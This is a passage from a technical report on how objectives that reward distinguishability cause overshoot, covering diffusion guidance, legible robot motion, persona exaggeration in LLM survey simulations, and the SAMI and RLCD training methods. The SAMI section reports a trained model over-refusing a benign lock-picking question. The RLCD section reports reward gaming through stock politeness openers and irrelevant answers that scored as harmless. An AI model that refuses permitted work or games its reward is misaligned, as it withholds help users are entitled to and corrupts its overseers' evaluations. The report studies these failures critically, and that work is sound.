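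Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, later found the exact distribution for the deterministic sampler. They corrected the tilt formula with a factor that adds up the disagreement between the conditional and unconditional scores along each sample's route. Their analysis shows that a constant guidance strength gives far more weight to the noisiest steps. They therefore varied the strength from step to step and found less colour saturation on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators. A designer can thus keep guidance and reduce overshoot by adjusting its strength at each step.

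### Magnified features

The square-root growth above assumes that the unconditional model has learned the exact mix of classes. Pfrommer and colleagues doubt that real unconditional models have, since these models produce much worse pictures than conditional ones. In their mathematical model, the pictures for one prompt form several clusters (say, flowers of different colours), while the unconditional distribution is a single broad bell curve around the average picture.

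With this set-up, they derived the guided distribution exactly. It has two parts. If μ is the average picture of the unconditional model and μₖ the centre of a cluster, guidance at strength γ aims for a cluster centred on

μ + γ × (μₖ − μ)

Each cluster's difference from the average picture therefore grows in proportion to γ, without levelling off. With only one cluster, the result is the same as in the earlier example of an unbounded likelihood ratio.

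The other part pulls samples towards the picture that the guided model would produce if its starting noise were zero everywhere. This reduces variety and trims the outer tails of the clusters, which offsets some of the magnification. However strong the guidance, the pull never reduces all the samples to a single picture.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested both parts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, and class-conditional models they trained on ImageNet. They clustered the generated pictures and measured each cluster's distance from the average unconditional picture. Higher guidance pushed the clusters outwards along the predicted lines but had no overall effect along random directions. This is slightly weaker evidence for the theory than it sounds, because they drew those lines towards the clusters seen at a guidance strength of 12, so some movement along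 them was to be expected.

The test of concentration is more convincing. It used prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions at a guidance strength of 1, such as an animal facing left or right. The guidance strength was then raised while the same 512 noise patterns were kept. As predicted, the version that appeared in the picture closest to zero noise became more common, while the other became less common but did not disappear. Which way an animal faces has nothing to do with how recognisable it is, so guidance also narrows features that are not mentioned in the prompt.

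The model assumes that conditional and unconditional pictures vary in the same way around their centres, an assumption Pfrommer and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. They also measured distances inside the generators' compressed representation of pictures, but a larger distance there does not establish that people would call a generated tiger more tiger-like than a real one.

### Classes without an edge

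Some classes have no edge to move towards because other classes surround them. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call a class a *surface class* if a flat sheet can pass through its centre with the centres of all other classes on one side. They proved that guidance moves samples of a surface class further outwards than ordinary sampling from the same noise would. The proof does not cover surrounded classes. This is consistent with the earlier three-level example, in which the outer levels moved and the middle one did not.

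In practice, most classes may be surface classes, because pictures vary in hundreds of ways at once. Three levels of formality lie on a line, so only two of them can be at its ends. But if the centres of a thousand classes were scattered at random in a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of them would be corners of the cloud, because each would be farther out than all the others in some direction.

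Jin and colleagues also measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5. As the guidance strength rose, the model's internal representations of the pictures grew longer (further from zero) and the colours became more saturated. Their remedy turns the representation towards the prompt and limits how much longer it can get. With this method, the pictures followed the prompt well at high guidance strengths and kept more natural colours. This suggests that changing the representation's direction can make a picture more recognisable, and that much of the excess saturation came from unnecessary length.

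High dimension can also reduce overshoot, as Pavasovic and colleagues found. In their simulations, strong guidance (16 on the scale used here) clearly overshot in two dimensions but had almost no effect in 200. In their account, guidance acts only early in sampling, before the sample has settled on a class. The model can then fill in the details as if there had been no guidance.

Their set-up provides the clean separation this requires, because the distance between the two class centres grows from 2.8 standard deviations in two dimensions to 28 in 200. Classes as different as tigers and teapots may be that far apart, but huskies and malamutes probably aren't. Their analysis also assumes exact scores and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. That noise may help to erase the effect of an early overshoot. Chidambaram and colleagues and Pfrommer and colleagues both studied samplers that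 don't add noise.

Real generators do produce oversaturated pictures at high guidance strengths, so at least one of these ideal conditions must fail in practice. The coarse unconditional model that Pfrommer and colleagues describe is a plausible cause. If it is, better unconditional models would reduce the exaggeration, and perhaps also the need for guidance.

### Robots that bend their path

Robotics engineers sometimes want a robot to exaggerate its movements. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two blocks side by side. The shortest path starts almost straight between them, so a person watching can't tell at first which block the arm will take. Swinging out to the right early makes the path longer, but it lets the person see that the arm is going for the right-hand block.

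Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa separated two properties of such movements in 2013. A path is *predictable* if it is what people expect once they know the goal, so it is usually the most efficient one. It is *legible* if people can quickly infer the goal from it. They scored legibility as

∫ P(g* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here g* is the true goal, P is the probability the observer assigns to g* after seeing the path so far, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the path. This is a distinguishability objective in which the goal is the conditioning and the other possible goals are the contrast set.

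Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, model the observer with a bell curve around each goal. Suppose the two blocks are one unit to the left and right of the centre line, and each curve has a standard deviation of one unit. When the arm is x units to the right of the centre line, the observer's probability for the right-hand block is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), exactly the same formula as for the formality classifier. Swinging wider to the right therefore always raises that probability a little, unless there is a third block further to the right.

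Without a limit, an optimiser could move the arm much too far out. In their follow-up work, Dragan and Srinivasa kept the movement within a set distance of the path people expect, as measured by the cost function. This limit serves the same purpose as a penalty for drift from a reference model.

The exaggeration can help people. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a later experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their guess about the robot's goal. Legible paths made the robot easier to interpret and the interaction more fluent, and gave people a stronger sense of collaboration. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) mentions that similar methods can show an oncoming pedestrian on which side a robot will pass. In such situations, an exaggerated path may be the right one even though it is less efficient.

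A wide swing is unnecessary when the robot's goal is already obvious. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) compared three diffusion-based controllers in simulation. An ordinary diffusion policy imitates demonstrations. Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 method by Bronars, Cheng and Xu, adds guidance away from the wrong goal. The new method, SCDP, checks whether another goal lies close enough to the robot's route to cause confusion, and makes the movement expressive only if one does.

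The table gives results for a wheeled robot that has to reach one of two goals in a room. "Separation" measures how far the robot keeps from the wrong goal, especially early on, and "efficiency" is higher for shorter paths. On both scales, 0 is the lowest value among the training demonstrations and 1 is the highest.

| Controller | Separation, confusing scene | Efficiency, confusing scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
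|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.06 | −0.07 |
| SCDP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In clear scenes, where nobody needed the extra information, Legibility Diffuser's average path was longer than any demonstration and stayed further from the wrong goal. It overshot both the demonstrations and what the situation required, and is the clearest example in robotics of the predicted effect. All three controllers reached the goal at least 98% of the time, so measuring only success would have missed the overshoot. The result calls for some caution because Legibility Diffuser's code was unavailable, so Jacquet Crétides and colleagues rebuilt it and set the guidance strength by hand. A lower setting would presumably have bent the paths less.

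SCDP avoids the problem mainly by learning from examples. It trains one small network on the most legible 20% of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient 20%, and switches between them. Because each network imitates demonstrated paths, it is unlikely to produce a path more extreme than those in its data. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran SCDP on a physical arm, but have not yet tested how people interpret the arm's movements.

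Shi and colleagues made legibility adjustable by degrees instead of just on or off. They generated many curved paths to each goal, ranked them by legibility, and gave each a label from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). They then trained a diffusion model to generate paths for a given label. In simulated reaching tasks, the paths changed smoothly as the label rose. With the label set to 1, the model matched Legibility Diffuser. In one two-dimensional test, the two scored 1.96 and 1.97 for separation, compared with 1.54 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 2.02 for the most legible paths in the data.

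The dial makes the degree of expressiveness part of the conditioning, and the model learns to match examples of that degree, so a path can be more expressive without being pushed harder away from the alternatives. However, the labels are ranks, so a path at 0.5 is halfway up the upper part of the ranking but not necessarily half as bent as a path at 1. All the tests were in simulation with an artificial observer, so nobody yet knows whether people see the steps as even.

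### Skills that barely differ

Skill discovery rewards recognisable behaviour even more directly, and it often fails to exaggerate anything. In 2018, Eysenbach, Gupta, Ibarz and Levine introduced DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It uses the discriminator-based reward described at the start of the report. For a random skill code z and a state s, such as the simulated robot's position and joint angles, the robot earns

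log q(z|s) − log p(z)

at each step, where q is the discriminator's probability for the right code and p the probability of drawing that code. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. The method adds a bonus for varied actions, but no task, no demonstrations and no standard for how a skill should look.

If the hypothesis held everywhere, such robots should exaggerate their movements. Some of DIAYN's robots did learn dramatic skills. A simulated cheetah, for instance, learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. But agents trained on mutual information often settle for simple, static skills, the problem Park and colleagues set out to fix. A robot with many legs can hold a slightly different pose for each code without walking anywhere. If the discriminator can identify 50 such poses with certainty, a robot with 50 equally likely skills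 already gets the maximum reward of log 50, or about 3.9, per step.

Legible motion and skill discovery use almost the same reward but very different observers, so the reward alone can't explain why legible motion produces sweeping gestures and skill discovery produces nearly invisible differences. In legible motion, the observer is a fixed model of a person who has to judge a movement early and by eye, whereas in skill discovery it is a network that receives the robot's joint angles directly and adapts to whatever differences the robot happens to produce.

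The observer's precision alone could account for a large gap. An observer can tell two poses apart 99.9% of the time if they differ by about 6.2 times the standard deviation of the observer's error. A sensor that reads an arm's angle with an error of 0.01 degrees therefore needs a difference of about 0.06 degrees, while a person who judges the same angle with an error of 5 degrees needs about 31 degrees.

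## Do language models exaggerate personas without such training?

Language models often exaggerate a persona when a prompt assigns them one, even though nobody trained them to make their personas recognisable. Any effect of a distinguishability objective has to be measured against the exaggeration that prompting alone produces. In robots, skill discovery often leads to no exaggeration even though it rewards them for being recognisable.

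### Putting a number on caricature

In CoMPosT, Cheng and colleagues put a number on each of their two checks for caricature. They tested GPT-4 in 2023, so their results are history, but later studies still build on the method. GPT-4 wrote comments for an online forum in the voice of 15 personas, such as "conservative" or "nonbinary", on topics that ranged from health to abortion. It wrote 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. The measurement works like this:

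1. Collect two sets of default comments. In one, GPT-4 writes about the topic as an unspecified "person". In the other, it writes as the persona but receives no topic.
2. Train a classifier to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's, and test it on comments it hasn't seen. Guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier does no better, the comments can't be caricatures and the measurement stops.
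3. Find the words that distinguish the two sets of defaults, and use another language model to convert the sentences that contain them into numerical vectors. The average vector for the persona's words minus the average for the topic's words gives a *persona-topic axis*. A comment scores higher the more closely its own vector points along this axis.

If s is the average score of a set of comments, the final measure is

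exaggeration = [s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)] / [s(persona only) − s(topic only)]

A score of 0 means the persona's comments stay on topic as much as the unspecified person's do, and a score of 1 means they reflect the persona as strongly as they would if GPT-4 had been given no topic.

The classifier identified every persona more often than chance, though comments by a "woman" or a "man" were the hardest to tell from the default. In a second setting, GPT-4 answered opinion-survey questions as if in an interview, and the average accuracy was above 95% for every persona. Rewarding the model for standing out from the default could have raised that accuracy only slightly.

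Exaggeration varied much more. On the forum, it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona's comments were about identity, while the unspecified person's were about computers.

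Both ends of this scale come from GPT-4's writing, so a high score shows that the text focuses on the persona at the expense of the topic, but not that real people would have mentioned their identity less. The score also misses some stereotypes. When given no topic, a simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner, and the "woman" comments contained various other gender stereotypes but had low exaggeration scores.

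### Simulated partisans

To measure overshoot by the human standard, researchers need to compare personas with real people. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, based each persona on a real respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large survey of US voters. Each persona described the respondent's demographics, ideology, party, vote and interests. If the respondent had rated a party, politician or organisation at 90 or above out of 100, the persona also included a line such as "You love Joe Biden". For ratings of 10 or below, the line used "You hate" instead.

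The simulated respondents then rated both parties on the same scale from 0 to 100, known as a feeling thermometer. The rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other is a standard measure of *affective polarisation*, the dislike between parties. With the full persona, the average gap was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. When Michailidis and colleagues deleted only the love and hate lines, the gap matched the ANES value. Deleting the party label and the vote as well made the gap too small. These results are for GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2 showed the same pattern.

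The persona's wording may account for part of this overshoot. The deleted lines restated the respondents' ratings in stronger words, and "hate" may be too strong for someone who gave a party 10 out of 100. The model then answered nearly the same question with those lines in its prompt.

With the full persona, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican described Democrats the same way. Deleting the love and hate lines hardly changed these judgments, which softened only when the party label was deleted too. The ANES has no comparable questions, so we can't calculate the size of the exaggeration, but real voters are surely not unanimous.

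Michailidis and colleagues also let 500 simulated users post, repost and follow one another on an imitation of Twitter. With full personas, almost nobody followed anyone from the other party. Removing the partisan lines from the public biographies made little difference. Removing them from the private personas as well brought cross-party ties close to the levels observed among politically active users of the real Twitter. No version of the persona matched both the thermometer ratings and the Twitter data.

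### Parties too far apart, members too alike

Models can also exaggerate partisans when the prompt doesn't mention love or hate. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models only a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the results for a survey on climate, taxes and other policies, scaled so that each human value is 1.

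| Measure (people = 1) | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

On two other surveys, Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern, with party gaps 1.39 to 1.76 times the size of the human gaps. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, exaggerated the most, so the problem has not gone away as models improved. However, it answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other two answered them separately, and this could have made its answers more uniform.

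The gap and the spread need separate measurements because either can make a group label look more important. Suppose two equally large parties are d points apart on a scale and each has a standard deviation of s. Party then explains this share of the variation:

d² / (d² + 4s²)

When the gap d and the spread s are both 1, the share is 20%. Doubling the gap raises the share to 50%, and so does halving the spread while both averages stay the same. Only the wider gap is overshoot in the average degree. The narrower spread is the extra uniformity that the earlier theory predicted from distinguishability objectives, and here it appears without such an objective.

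Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report an extreme case in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Too little variation among simulated people with similar political views could produce much of that difference. But in a separate test of choosing a target group for marketing, the models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. The bigger models in that study exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest.

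Personas can overreact to new information too. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared simulated voters with 526 real ones who had received balanced briefings on policy. The real voters' hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among voters simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points. It rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1 and barely changed with DeepSeek V3.

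Hostility also fell when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, by 0.75 points in both Gemini and GPT-5.1. More than half of Gemini's drop after the briefing may therefore have had nothing to do with the political arguments.

### Differences that shrink or vanish

Other studies have found that models express personas too weakly. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave eleven open-weight models the demographic records of real survey respondents, along with eight of each person's earlier answers. They looked at pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points. In the typical model, the differences between these groups were about a fifth of their real size.

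The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on their attitudes. Differences between income groups reached 0.71 times their size among humans. Differences in attitudes between religious groups disappeared in the typical model and sometimes reversed. Among human respondents, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models made atheists the more likely group to say this.

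This conflicts with the results on partisans less than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues compared many kinds of groups, and a model could exaggerate differences between parties while understating those between religions. Their ratio also covers only groups that really differ, so it can't measure differences that a model invents. Chen and colleagues looked for invented differences and found them in up to 41% of cases in cross-cultural data.

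Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on a respondent's demographic label or on the respondent's earlier answers. They paired each respondent's earlier answers with the demographic record of another respondent chosen at random. In one survey, the typical model's answers reproduced 36% of the real group differences when sorted by the record in the prompt, but only 12% when sorted by the respondents' true groups. The models therefore relied heavily on the label, even though the differences they produced were usually too small. Answering from a stereotype need not lead to exaggeration, because the stereotype may be wrong or weaker than the real difference.

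The direction of the error also depends on the model. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate ANES respondents choosing friends from among themselves. With two Llama models and the larger of two Qwen models, Democrats and Republicans favoured friends from their own party more than the real respondents reported. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model mainly gave everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends.

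### Prompted personalities

Models can also be compared with people on personality questionnaires, which often measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), models' answers overlap most with people's on extraversion. On the other four traits, models generally score higher than people and vary less, with neuroticism reversed so that a high score means emotional stability. A prompt for high agreeableness therefore has less room to raise a model's score than an average person's.

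That might be why prompts affect some traits more than others. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to hold conversations with one trait set high, and a second model rated the result. Across three roles, including a salesperson and a customer, the trait prompt accounted for about 93% of the variation in neuroticism but only 5% in agreeableness. The study had no human reference level, so these figures show how far a prompt can move a trait but not whether that is too far.

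One comparison with people found no obvious exaggeration. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered a Big Five questionnaire as fictional characters such as Tony Soprano, and the characters' scores fell within the range of 300,000 human responses. This test is lenient because that many responses probably cover nearly the whole scale. Scores can also be realistic on each trait but unrealistic in combination. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the traits of prompted personalities were more correlated than they are in people, much as Bang and colleagues' partisans linked unrelated issues.

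A persona that is obvious in a questionnaire may also have little effect on what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, and the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. Psychologists would expect agreeable people to give in more often when someone disagrees with them, but the models became no more likely to give in to users. *ANIMASK* (2026) found something similar in replays of forty books and scripts. The characters' personas remained detectable, but the stories drifted from the originals because the models' default behaviour limited what the characters did.

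### Why would a prompt alone exaggerate?

Models may have picked up stereotypes from their training text, as one result suggests. In the United States, people of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six of Wang and colleagues' eleven models predicted the reverse. A statistical model that the researchers fitted to real survey answers, using the same information about each respondent, made no such reversals, so the mistake must come from what the language models learned in training. All eleven had been through *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so the result can't show which stage of training is responsible.

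The persona description might also cause exaggeration, because it usually lists what sets a person apart and omits the many ordinary facts that would dilute it. If so, adding ordinary facts should help. Michailidis and colleagues told half of their simulated users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, but political polarisation stayed the same. Bang and colleagues found that adding hobbies and daily routines worked clearly less well than adding lines that described a person as, say, more conservative on climate policy than most people with similar politics. The facts that reduce exaggeration seem to be those that go against the persona's label.

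More detail about a person can even increase the exaggeration. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, simulated 1,186 real users of X (formerly Twitter). When they told DeepSeek only that a user leaned Republican, about 45% of its replies leaned Republican. When they instead gave it the user's nickname, biography and past tweets, the figure rose to 95%. For politically neutral users, the same change cut the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. A shortage of facts can't explain these results, but selective facts could, since the tweets came from a collection about the 2024 US election and so showed people at their most political.

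Models may also exaggerate personas because they read prompts cooperatively. In conversation, people usually mention a fact because it matters. A survey records everyone's party whether or not they care about it, but a model given the prompt "You are a strong Democrat" may take it as a hint that party should shape the answer. Michailidis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they call salience. It fits their finding that the love and hate lines mainly affected the thermometer ratings, while the party label affected judgments of character. Even the soccer lines split the simulated users into camps, and the split tended to widen as political lines disappeared. GPT-6.1-Sol also took prompts literally in Bang and colleagues' experiments. If the prompt described someone as unusually conservative on one issue, the model applied this equally to every question about that issue.

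Deleting a line can't prove this explanation, though, because it removes both the fact and the hint that the fact matters. A cleaner test would keep the fact and explain that the survey asks everyone about it. The closest test so far is an instruction that Bang and colleagues added to their personas, saying that real people often hold mixed views. It loosened the links between issues, but mainly by making the answers more random. With this and similar remedies, Qwen's simulated respondents switched sides on a question about twice as often as real people did when asked again ten days later.

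Post-training could contribute as well. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have had no post-training. They measured hostility as the gap between how partisans rate their own party and how the other side rates it, on qualities such as morality and intelligence. Among real people, this gap was about 1.6 points for both parties. Base models given short demographic labels produced gaps of only 0.05 to 0.69, and long invented life stories raised them to between 0.70 and 1.32.

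GPT-4o, a post-trained model, came closer to the human averages, with gaps of 1.26 and 1.49. But its answers varied so little that, relative to their spread, its gaps were over 60% larger than people's. This isn't a fair test of post-training, because GPT-4o also received written analyses of each life story, which the base models did not.

Exaggeration doesn't require post-training, even if post-training makes it more common. Kang and colleagues also measured how far people overestimate the strength of the other party's feelings. For Republicans, the real figure was 1.18, but two Qwen base models given short labels reached about 4.5.

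To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to give the same personas to a model before and after post-training and compare both versions with people. Han and colleagues made only the before-and-after comparison, without personas. In six pairs of models, the post-trained version's Big Five answers varied 40% less across repeats of the questionnaire. This reduced variation could explain why simulated members of a group are too alike, but not why the groups are too far apart. Post-training also often includes learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so models that exaggerate "from a prompt alone" may already have had some contrastive training.

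## What happens when a model is trained to make its principles identifiable?

Experiments that start from base models avoid this uncertainty, because the researchers supply all the contrastive training. Fränken and colleagues ran such experiments in 2024 with SAMI (Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information). SAMI is the purest case of a distinguishability objective in language models, because it uses no human ratings or example answers. The models are now old, but researchers still build on the method.

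### How SAMI works

In SAMI, the conditioning is a *constitution*, which here means a list of two principles. Training has four steps:

1. A language model writes each principle together with its opposite, or *antithesis*. One principle asks for answers with "depth and clarity", and its antithesis for "vague and ambiguous" ones. Two principles and their antitheses combine into four constitutions.
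2. For each user question, SAMI draws two constitutions, and the model in training writes an answer under each.
3. The model calculates the log probability of both answers under both constitutions, which gives a two-by-two table.
4. Training adjusts the model so that each answer fits its own constitution better than the other one.

Suppose the two constitutions are "write formally" and "write casually", and the table looks like this:

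| | Formal answer | Casual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under "write formally" | −10 | −13 |
| Under "write casually" | −11 | −11 |

SAMI rewards high values on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which pairs each answer with its own constitution. It first converts each row into probabilities that add up to 1. The formal answer gets 0.95 in the top row, and the casual answer gets 0.50 in the bottom row. SAMI then does the same for each column, which gives 0.73 for the formal answer's own constitution and 0.88 for the casual answer's. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, or 0.30. It would be 0.69 if all four entries were equal, and it approaches 0 as each answer fits only its own constitution.

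Suppose training lowers the two mismatched entries by 3 each, to −16 and −14. The loss drops to 0.02, although neither answer has become more likely under its own constitution. If all four entries then fell by 20, the loss would stay at 0.02, because it depends only on the differences between them. But the model would be about 500 million times less likely to write either answer, and the loss doesn't restrict what it writes instead. This is probably how too much training leads to the "gibberish" that Fränken and colleagues warned about.

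The way SAMI collects answers also affects how strongly the loss changes the model. Suppose the model chose its words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and a certain mildly formal answer appeared 70% of the time under "write formally" and 30% under "write casually". The column half of the loss would be lowest if the model assigned those same shares, which it already does before training, so that half would not sharpen the difference between answers under the two instructions.

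However, Fränken and colleagues always had the model generate the most probable next word, so each constitution produces only one answer to a question. The loss treats that answer as belonging entirely to that constitution, even if the answer is mild. The model can reduce the loss by separating the constitutions more sharply, even if it already separated them to the right degree. With only two constitutions, the reward can't exceed one bit, so this pressure weakens as the model becomes certain.

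### Three experiments

Each experiment had three rounds of training. Every round started again from the base model but used answers written by the previous round's model. The rounds had two, four and six gradient steps (adjustments of the model's weights), or twice as many in the last experiment. The final model was therefore only six or twelve steps from the base model, so the results below show what SAMI does after very little training.

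The first experiment used questions to a chatbot, with principles about being helpful and harmless. The second used summaries of Reddit posts, which had to be concise and comprehensive. Either Claude 3 Opus or the much weaker Mistral 7B Instruct wrote the principles. In the third experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote twenty principles for summaries, such as using pirate jargon or emojis. The model was trained on fifteen of them, and the remaining five (satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic) were used only for testing.

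GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with another model's and chose whichever followed the constitution better. The table shows how often the trained model won after three rounds.

| Task | Model | Against its base model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, helpfulness questions | Mistral 7B | 66% | about 55% |
| Chat, harmlessness questions | Mistral 7B | 77% | 57% |
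| Summaries, weak principle writer | Mistral 7B | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries, weak principle writer | Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries, strong principle writer | Mistral 7B | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries, strong principle writer | Mixtral 8x7B | 62% | 68% |
| Varied summaries, training principles | Llama 3 70B | 60% | – |
| Varied summaries, held-out principles | Llama 3 70B | 63% | – |

When Llama first wrote out how it would apply the principles, its win rates rose to 68% for the training principles and 67% for the held-out ones. The held-out results suggest that the model became better at following principles in general, since learning only a private code for each training principle would have given it no advantage on new ones.

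Some of the trained model's wins came from fixing basic faults, not from exaggerating traits. One summary by the untrained Mistral 7B repeated the same sentence about a jealous girlfriend until it was cut off, while the trained model summarized the post normally.

### Answers that announce their principles

The sample answers are better evidence than the win rates of how much training changed the model's behaviour. Asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the untrained Mistral 7B gave one in six steps. The trained model gave almost the same six steps but introduced them as "a detailed and insightful recipe", which repeats two adjectives from its constitution. This made the answer easier to identify, but the recipe was no more detailed. The added phrase is an example of the markers that the theory predicted.

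Training also changed how the model answered a question about picking a lock. The untrained model explained which tools to use and how. The trained model replied that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions and recommended a locksmith. Its constitution said to offer alternatives to illegal, unethical or harmful requests, and the model applied this to a question that could easily have come from a hobbyist or someone locked out of their own home. For such a user, the answer is too cautious.

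The antitheses make this kind of overshoot easy. The opposite of the harmless principle was to disregard ethics and the law, and no constitution described excessive caution. A contrast set this coarse pushes the model towards exaggeration, because an overcautious answer is at least as easy to tell from a reckless one as a sensible answer is. Fränken and colleagues tried to prevent evasive answers by removing those that began with "I'm sorry" from the training data, but this filter would have missed the near-refusal about locks, which began with "I understand your request".

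Training didn't always make the model more cautious, though. The untrained model refused to suggest any pranks with a pen, while the trained one suggested several harmless ones. The contrast set also included vague, unhelpful answers, which may have discouraged blanket refusals. Fränken and colleagues did not count how often the trained model refused reasonable requests, so these examples can't show which effect was more common.

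### What the judge could measure

GPT-4 judged which answer was "more aligned" with the constitution. A judge asked that question may well prefer the answer that expresses a principle more strongly, even when it is too strong. The win rates therefore show that SAMI moved the models in the right direction, but not whether it moved them too far.

In the third experiment, preferring the stronger expression of a principle was correct, because all twenty principles called for as much of a quality as possible and so could not be overshot. For example, under a principle that called for the fewest words necessary, Llama's summary of one post shrank from 32 words to about a dozen after training. The shorter summary expressed the principle more strongly and also followed it more closely.

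Overdoing a style can still damage the content. In one pirate-style summary, the trained model described a man who had found a new girlfriend after a breakup as "walkin' the plank with someone new". Walking the plank is a form of execution, so the phrase misdescribes the new relationship.

The second experiment is a better test, because GPT-4 had to weigh conciseness and comprehensiveness together. A summary that overdoes one usually falls short on the other. The trained models still beat their base models in 62% to 71% of comparisons, so light training with SAMI can improve answers without pushing a single quality to an extreme.

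The chatbot's answers became longer over the three rounds, although nobody had asked for this. Fränken and colleagues attribute the increase to the way the loss normalises across answers. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, they calculated separate win rates for answers longer than the base model's and for the rest, then averaged the two. In the second experiment, where one principle was that summaries should be concise, the summaries by models with Claude's principles became shorter.

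### Training with opposite prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used opposite prompts differently in an older method, *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). They asked a model for a "harmless response" and a "harmful response" to the same message, then labelled the first as better without checking it. A second model learned to predict these labels. They then trained the first model using the second model's score as the reward, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

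The second model is an observer that learns to tell which prompt produced an answer. If it does so perfectly, its score for an answer y is

log [ p(y | harmless prompt) / p(y | harmful prompt) ] + a constant

This reward is a log likelihood ratio with no upper limit, the kind for which the theory predicts the most overshoot. The drift penalties that Yang and colleagues tried were also weak, with β between 0.001 and 0.032. At these values, training to the theoretical optimum would raise the likelihood ratio to a power between about 31 and 1,000.

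The researchers stopped training early because quality fell if it went on too long. But they mostly chose the length of training and the strength of the penalty by taking the combination with the highest average reward. This favoured the model whose answers the observer could most easily recognise as harmless or helpful.

The RLCD paper compares its method with ordinary fine-tuning on answers to the positive prompt, which is a matching objective. In a test of harmlessness with LLaMA 7B, human judges found practically no difference between the two, scoring RLCD 4.51 on average and fine-tuning 4.49. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's answers in 69.7% of cases. The human judges and GPT-4 saw different numbers of examples and used different scales, but their disagreement is a reason to be careful with GPT-4's verdicts on SAMI. On helpfulness, human judges clearly preferred RLCD, by 5.73 to 3.27.

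RLCD also produced its own markers. In early tests, the model quickly discovered that it could raise its reward by starting most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Yang and colleagues responded by removing many mentions of politeness from the prompts. (Three of the five sample chatbot answers from SAMI also begin by thanking the user.)

The model overshot most clearly when the opposite prompts differed only in harmlessness and no longer mentioned helpfulness. After training, it often gave answers unrelated to the conversation. Irrelevant answers are very unlikely to harm anyone, and GPT-4 still judged the trained model less harmful than the untrained one in 80.8% of comparisons. Measuring only harmlessness couldn't reveal that the model had become worse in other ways.

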